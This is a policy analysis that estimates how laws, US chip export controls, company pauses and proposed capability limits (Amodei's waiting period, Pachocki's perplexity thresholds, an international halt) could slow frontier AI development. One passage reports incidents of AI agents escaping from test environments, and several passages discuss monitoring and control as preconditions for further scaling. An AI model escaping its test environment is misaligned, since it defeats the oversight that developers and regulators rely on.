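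The monitoring overhead of 2026 is also about 20%, but it grows with the research it covers. OpenAI's rules do not allow the most capable models to train with tools unless the monitors are running. The Superalignment team had to ask for chips that other teams also wanted, so OpenAI could miss the 2023 target by turning down requests. OpenAI could weaken the monitoring rule too, but it would have to change a condition for running its own experiments.

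## Laws and export controls

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training voluntarily in 2026 and could resume when they were satisfied. A law can bind every developer in a jurisdiction, and the companies cannot lift it. But the main AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly require disclosure and reporting, and none requires frontier developers to get permission before training a model. The clearest attempt to slow AI development by law is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China.

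### Reading a law for its effect on pace

A law can apply to training, to a developer's internal use of a model, to its release, or to its adoption. Rules on training or internal use can slow research directly, but rules on particular products rarely do. For example, an EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Even so, a developer can comply without delaying its next training run.

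How much a law slows development depends as much on what it requires as on the stage at which it applies. Disclosure requirements take staff time but seldom stop work. An audit can delay work that has to wait for the auditor to finish. Requiring permission can cause the longest delays, because the developer has to wait in a regulator's queue.

If every new generation of models has to wait for permission before training, the rule reduces the rate of progress:

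delay = D × w/g

Here D is the number of months to the milestone without the rule, g is the normal number of months between generations, and w is the extra wait for each generation. With a new generation every six months and a two-month wait, a milestone 13.5 months away arrives 4.5 months late. If half of progress continues during the wait, the delay is about two months. If developers can apply while preparing the run, there may be no delay. If the two-month wait came before release instead, it would make each public model two months late but would hardly affect a laboratory milestone.

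### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Stages covered | Main demand | Permission needed? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Development and release | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reports | No | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Internal use and release | Disclosure, incident reports | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Internal use and release | Disclosure, incident reports | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
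| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly release | Disclosure and independent audits | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Company controls | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document the models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training ends, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

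The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It began by sending formal requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

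On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission could open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, so enforcement had apparently not gone that far by late November.

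The American state laws rely on disclosure too. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours, and Illinois' SB 315 adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the law applies even to systems the public has never used. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so much of the research they describe will already have happened by the time the state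 receives them.

One provision could still affect training by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties if they don't. If a developer promises in its framework not to train a model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise could violate the law. But the developer can weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

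California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the state certify models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification was optional, so it would have delayed only developers that chose to wait for it. The Paypers' comparison of state frameworks includes SB 53 but not SB 813, so a forecaster would need to check the state's records before counting SB 813 as a binding rule.

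The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In September, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Of the American proposals, hers comes closest to regulating the work that could speed up AI development most, but it would not require developers to get permission.

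### Models that governments held back

The US government has held back finished models without a law designed for the purpose. Its June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

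The government lifted the order after 18 days. However, Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to test before broad release. This testing will delay a release only if it takes longer than Anthropic's other preparations.

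OpenAI went through a similar process without a formal order. At the Trump administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected customers whom the government had individually cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI may have had little choice. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model publicly without approval. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman told employees the restricted release was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the restrictions.

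Neither case shows that a training run was late. If Anthropic had lost all AI help for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and its pace had fallen to 76% of normal, as in the earlier estimate, later milestones would have slipped by four and a half days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because its staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

A longer order could do more damage by driving researchers away. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicts that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. That would slow the American companies even after the order ended, but the researchers would continue some of their work elsewhere.

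There appears to be no documented case of an AI safety law delaying a frontier training run. Disputes over European regulation can slow adoption in Europe, which is easy to mistake for slower development at the frontier. In 2024, for example, Meta cited regulatory uncertainty when it withheld the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images from users in the EU, but it had already trained those models and released them elsewhere.

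### The price of compliance

Frontier developers do not seem to have published what these laws cost them. The best-known official estimate, from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, is that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. High-risk systems include software for recruitment and other sensitive uses, so the figure cannot be applied directly to a frontier model.

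The RAISE Act's threshold for training runs is 10²⁶ operations, which would take an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed about 69 million hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a run at the threshold costs about $140 million, and a run ten times larger costs $1.4 billion. A developer that employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each would spend $25 million a year, which is 18% of the cost of the smaller run but less than 2% of the cost of the larger one.

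For the biggest developers, the expense is smaller still. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The 50 compliance staff would cost less than one day of that compute. Hiring them would also take few people away from research, since many would be lawyers and policy specialists.

The penalties are also small compared with spending on research compute. The maximum under the RAISE Act for a repeat violation is $3 million, about two hours of Anthropic's research compute. A fine of 3% of the company's 2025 revenue would be $138 million, or about four days of research compute. A fine based on 2026 revenue would be much larger. For OpenAI, 3% of its expected 2026 revenue is just over $1 billion.

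Exclusion from a market could cost a developer more than either. A developer that lost a fifth of its revenue and cut its compute in proportion would fall 0.32 doublings behind, or about two months if compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending has. Like other lost revenue, this loss would probably take a year or more to affect research.

### Whether the rules add up

AI laws may do little to slow development because they overlap with what developers already do. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks and tested their models before these laws took effect. One set of tests can support reports to several governments. Anthropic wants binding rules for the whole industry, which it would be less likely to request if it expected them to slow it down much, though it may also expect them to burden its competitors more.

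The opposing argument is that each modest rule takes up time from the same scarce staff, and the number of rules keeps growing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that states may define AI products differently and make contradictory demands. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so.

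These counts exaggerate the burden on frontier research because they include laws on all kinds of AI products. CCIA, a trade group, also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so even if the group's assumptions are right, the estimate provides almost no evidence about how much state laws slow training.

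Reviews by several governments delay a developer longer if they happen one after another. Four 30-day reviews take 30 days if they run at the same time, but 120 days if each government waits for the previous one's result. A change demanded by one government could also force the developer to repeat tests for the others. None of the rules in the table currently makes one government's review wait for another's.

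Laws could still become stricter in stages. SB 53 began requiring disclosure in January 2026, SB 315 will require audits a year later, and a business group called Leadership Now Project wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. But lawmakers have also loosened rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a privacy group thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. A forecast should therefore assign a probability to permission requirements instead of assuming that disclosure laws will lead to them.

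### Evidence from apps and medical devices

Experience with other technologies shows that regulation can have large effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

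This finding suggests that laws could harm small companies that build products on AI models, but it is a poor guide to frontier training. Many apps earn little, so a modest legal cost can make them unprofitable, whereas the heaviest duties in the RAISE Act apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. The number of apps also measures variety rather than the quality of the best ones. If half as many companies trained frontier models, the best model might still improve nearly as fast, especially if the remaining companies bought the others' chips.

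Medical devices are a closer comparison for a law that requires permission. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to American regulators waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the next company. The length of the wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it fell considerably once regulators published objective guidelines.

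Every frontier model would be the first of its kind in at least some abilities, so developers could face the longer wait with each release. A 7.2-month wait would be longer than the usual gap between the leading American developers. But regulators can test a model's hacking ability in days or weeks, whereas a medical device's effects on patients can take months to appear. The finding about guidelines probably applies better to AI. Anthropic complained that the Fable 5 order gave no specific details of the government's concern, and clear tests agreed in advance could have shortened the dispute.

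### Chip controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the limits, and the government later tightened the rules to cover some of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these weaker chips, the H800. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

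Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese restrictions were an obstacle as well as American ones. Reuters had reported in January that Chinese customs officials were refusing to let the H200 in.

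The 880,000 approved chips would have been a large addition. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so if all of them had been H200s, they would have provided about 80% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 in July. Spread across many buyers, they would have supported much smaller training runs than they could at a single site.

Chinese developers say the shortage affects them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company, while money was not. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models, partly because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, leaving little for new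 research. Developers may blame chips for weaknesses that have other causes, but the V3.2 report identifies the specific ability that suffered.

Shortages can also push developers to try substitutes that fail. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent problems training its R2 model on Huawei's chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. The company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and missed its planned May launch. This is the closest to a documented case of government policy delaying a major training run. But the account comes from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek was behind the frontier at the time.

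### What offsets the controls

Smugglers have supplied China with some of the AI chips that export controls were meant to block. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Because that range is so wide, any precise estimate of the controls' effect is doubtful.

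Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, to its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Members of both parties want stricter controls in the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, but Congress had not settled the text by the start of December.

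China can also make its own AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had reason to present the controls as effective, and Huawei's output has probably risen since. But Huawei needs advanced memory and chipmaking equipment, which the controls also restrict.

More efficient methods, like those DeepSeek used for V3, reduce the compute a developer needs. But they help a Chinese developer catch up only if its rivals do not use them too. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American companies can adopt its improvements and run them on more chips.

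A rough rule converts a shortage of chips into a delay in capability:

delay = c × T × log₂(k)

Here c is the share of progress that comes from compute, T is the time the unrestricted developer's compute takes to double, and k is the factor by which the controls reduce the restricted developer's compute. If the controls leave it with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have, k is 4. With compute growing 3.5-fold a year, T is 6.6 months. If compute accounts for half of progress, c is 0.5 and the controls delay the restricted developer by about 6.6 months. If smuggling, foreign rentals and domestic chips double its compute, k falls to 2 and the delay to 3.3 months.

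The delay stays constant only if k does. It grows if Chinese compute keeps expanding more slowly than it would without the controls, and shrinks if Huawei catches up. The calculation understates the effect if a shortage of compute for experiments slows algorithmic progress, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

Export controls slow Chinese developers, but American companies lead, so this delay usually should not count in a forecast of when any developer first reaches a milestone. The controls might even bring that date forward slightly. Memory and packaging are scarce, so when Nvidia makes fewer chips for China, its suppliers can put more of their capacity into chips for American data centres. The controls would delay the milestone only if a Chinese developer would otherwise have reached it first, or if competition from China would have pushed American companies to move faster.

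## Agreed speed limits, and developers that do not slow down

When one developer pauses, its rivals can catch up. Suppose the leader stops for p weeks while a rival g weeks behind continues at the leader's old speed. If p is less than g, the leader restarts while it is still ahead, and the frontier is delayed by p weeks. If p is greater than g, the rival catches up after g weeks and sets the frontier from then on, so the delay is g weeks. The delay is therefore the smaller of p and g, so a six-week pause with a rival four weeks behind delays the frontier by four weeks.

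The same reasoning covers any number of developers, each with a gap (how far it trails the leader) and a pause (how long it stops):

delay = smallest value of (gap + pause) among all developers

For example, suppose the leader and a rival four weeks behind agree to stop for 12 weeks, but a third developer, ten weeks behind, refuses. Adding each developer's lag to its pause gives 12, 16 and 10 weeks, so the frontier is delayed by ten weeks, the smallest of the three. Extending the agreement to a year would not increase the delay, because the third developer would already be in the lead. The rule assumes that all developers progress at the same speed. If the developer that takes the lead is slower than the original leader, it may hold the lead only briefly, and the eventual delay is closer to p.

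### How far behind the rivals are

Amodei puts the gaps between the leading American developers at a few months at most, and the index scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were less than two months apart. Microsoft is further back. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 base model predicts text about as well as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, more than four months earlier. The dates when the two companies finished pretraining would give a better estimate of the gap.

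ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, or buy the same RL environments at a lower price. They also benefit from published research and stolen secrets.

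It is harder to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. Many of the best now come from Chinese companies, so the gap between those companies and the frontier may be a better guide. Companies cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it, even under an agreement, so developers who refuse to slow down can keep using it for research.

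The table shows how much a pause would delay the frontier if everyone ahead of the developer in the first column joined it.

| Best developer that keeps going | Gap | Delay from a six-week pause | Delay from a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest American rival | Just under 2 months | 6 weeks | Just under 2 months |
| Chinese developers, following as now | 6 to 7 months | 6 weeks | 6 to 7 months |
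| Chinese developers, unable to follow | 13 to 14 months | 6 weeks | 12 months |

The third row is an upper limit for a halt that only American companies observe. Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models at first, but would lose that help as they caught up.

Google released new models while Anthropic's pretraining run was on hold. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have trained these models earlier, so the releases don't show what it was training in November, but there is no sign that it was waiting for Anthropic.

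### What Anthropic has promised to do alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped an unconditional commitment to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change should have little effect on a forecast of the frontier, because a company with a small lead can delay the frontier by no more than that lead. It could matter more for an agreement between companies, since each may be willing to stop only if the others are also required to.

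By June, Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The six-week delay to pretraining doesn't depend on rivals slowing down too, but Anthropic decides when it ends.

Anthropic has also introduced its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Anthropic's prospectus states that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

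### Amodei's legal waiting period

Jasmine Sun recalls in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that calls for a common slowdown gained attention after an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, at the end of July and the reports on the Hugging Face attack that followed. Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The proposal would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

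His November essay goes further and sets out five principles for a federal law, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, submit to outside testing, and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The fourth principle would limit recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would limit the pace of the most powerful models.

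The fourth principle includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exemptions for safety work. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. For the fifth principle, he prefers capability limits to caps on compute. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond a certain capability without matching safeguards, and an agency would set the thresholds.

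Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The waiting period would be harder to enforce because it concerns how staff use a model inside the company. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research.

### How much the waiting period would slow research

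The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Let a be the share of a developer's present pace that comes from AI help, d the number of days in which that help doubles, and w the wait in days. If researchers have to use models that are w days older, then

loss of pace = a × (1 − 2^(−w/d))

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, so a is one half, and that the extra speed doubles every five months, or about 152 days. The last column below gives the delay the rule would cause to a milestone that would otherwise be 13.5 months away, allowing for continued growth in AI's help.

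| Wait | Loss of pace at first | Loss of pace after ten months | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% | 10 days |
| 60 days | 12% | 19% | 1.5 months |
| 90 days | 17% | 27% | 2.2 months |

Under these assumptions, the percentage loss grows but the delay never exceeds the wait, because AI's contribution reaches each level w days later than it otherwise would and the researchers' own contribution is not delayed. The delay could exceed the wait if late help also made the next model late, since the delays would then add up from one generation to the next. If AI's help stopped growing, the rule would cause no loss, because a three-month-old model would be as useful as a new one.

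AI may have slightly less than doubled the pace. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. With a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI would supply 38% of the present pace, and a 90-day wait would initially cut the pace by 13% instead of 17%. The doubling time matters at least as much. If AI has doubled the pace but the extra speed takes ten months to double, a 90-day wait would initially cut the pace by 9%.

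In practice, a 14-day rule could slow development even less. A developer that already spends two weeks testing a new model before giving it to researchers would lose no time. A company might also improve its models in small steps, none large enough to trigger the rule, so the legal definition of a much more powerful model would need care.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A 90-day wait would provide only a small part of that time. To gain a year, an agency would have to extend the wait several times, or the law would have to rely on the thresholds in the fifth principle.

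### Pachocki's capability thresholds

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone he suggested was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports.

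Pachocki would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of n tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position i. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI models' scores on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at 0.76 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know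 what they will be.

A shared limit would need comparable scores, but companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's method splits the same passage into 20% fewer tokens, an equally good model scores 0.95 instead of 0.76. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models because it used the same tokenization method and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test text. Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would stop differences in tokenization from affecting the scores. Companies would still need a common test set that nobody had trained on.

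The other, more serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining and misses most of what RL and longer reasoning add. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have prevented little of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Such a limit would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Ajeya Cotra welcomed the publication and considers perplexity a natural basis for limits. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

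A threshold causes no delay until a developer reaches it. From then on it acts as a ceiling, and the delay lasts until the safeguards are ready:

delay = date the safeguards are ready − date the developer would have passed the limit

If the safeguards are ready before a developer would pass the limit, the threshold causes no delay. If a developer would have passed the limit in June 2027 but adequate monitoring is not ready until September, for example, the delay is three months. Pachocki has named neither the limit nor the exact milestone, so a forecaster cannot yet put dates into the formula.

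### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November. They want a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

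OpenAI says it paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" and often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that shared standards are meant to stop cautious companies from falling behind. Under the lone-pause rule, shared standards would also make a halt more effective, because the nearest rival would halt too.

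The proposal relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. It does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants a law to enforce the limits.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Likely form of delay |
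|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | Use of its own new models in capability research | Anthropic | At most about two weeks |
| Amodei's waiting period | The same, for 60 to 90 days, at all frontier developers | A government agency, with embedded evaluators | About one to three months unless extended |
| Pachocki's thresholds | Progress past an agreed capability level | Not specified | Until monitoring improves |
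| Altman and Brockman's limit | Capability relative to people | Not specified | Until safeguards or human abilities improve |
| International halt | Frontier development in all participating countries | A verification system nobody has yet designed | Length of the halt, if everyone joins |

### An international halt

In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Scientific American reported. The leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

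*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law. Such pauses would be easier to agree on than a general halt, because they start only when a model fails a test, but they need tests that every developer accepts.

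Competition law may also be an obstacle, since companies in the same market would be agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Amodei opposes a full pause. In his November essay he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, because AI could do a great deal of good, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies to an American pause but not to one that includes China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined.

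If every developer stopped for a year, later milestones might slip by less than a year, because factories would keep making chips during the halt and developers would restart with more compute.

### Whether outsiders could verify compliance

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to its 14 days. Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone records which jobs use the new model, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. The two are often hard to separate, since a better grader for training can serve both purposes.

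Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even evaluators who see a lot may be unable to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

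Checking a 90-day wait would still be easier than checking a promise to do less capability research. An evaluator would need to know when training ended and which projects used the model during the wait, and the company's computer logs should contain both. But the logs would not settle disputes over which work was exempt, and an evaluator without complete access might miss a project.

### Advantages for the largest companies

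Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers favour companies that can afford many lawyers, and that these companies then help write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to ensure that regulators can be trusted. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted to shape regulation to protect itself from competitors.

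The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Amodei's June proposal also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The waiting period would probably burden the leader most, because it restricts a company's use of its own much more powerful models, and a developer well behind the frontier has none that would qualify. But Tech Trenches points out that a company trying to reach the frontier would pay the same overhead for testing and embedded evaluators as Anthropic, with far less money. If that kept out a potential leader, the law could slow the frontier in a way the waiting-period calculation doesn't include. This effect is likely to be small over the next year or two, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic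 are already at or near the frontier.

Sacks has also argued that product liability could take the place of a new law. Amodei replies that AI companies should face both. He does not want compliance with the law to protect them from lawsuits, and he thinks states should remain free to set stricter rules.

### Rivals in China

ChinaTalk concludes that China is less likely than many people think to take the lead if American companies slow down. That risk is the usual objection to an American slowdown. If American companies gave up some compute or used less AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. By the same rule that converts a chip shortage into a delay, giving up half of their compute would set them back about 3.3 months, or roughly half of a lead of six to seven months. In the illustration above, a 90-day wait sets them back 2.2 months, or about a third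 of that lead. Either loss alone would leave American companies ahead, even if Chinese developers did not slow down.

Holding back public releases might not reduce the lead. If Chinese developers gain six months from following American ones, and American companies keep their models private for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. Delaying releases would have little effect on when a milestone is reached inside a laboratory. The argument also depends on how China catches up, because stolen secrets and ideas that spread between researchers can reach China without a public release.

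Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. He supports three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he also wants action against distillation and model theft. These measures would widen the gap g, so American companies could pause for longer before a Chinese developer took the lead.

### How the two governments have responded

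President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagreed with the call, according to The Indian Express. The voluntary White House accord does not oblige any of the companies to slow down, but it gives them a place to discuss common standards, and Pachocki or his colleagues could propose perplexity limits there.

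China's response was also hostile. Alberto, a commentator reporting second-hand, writes that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. This reading is understandable because Amodei supports export controls. The controls may reassure Americans that a slowdown is safe, but they give China less reason to join one.

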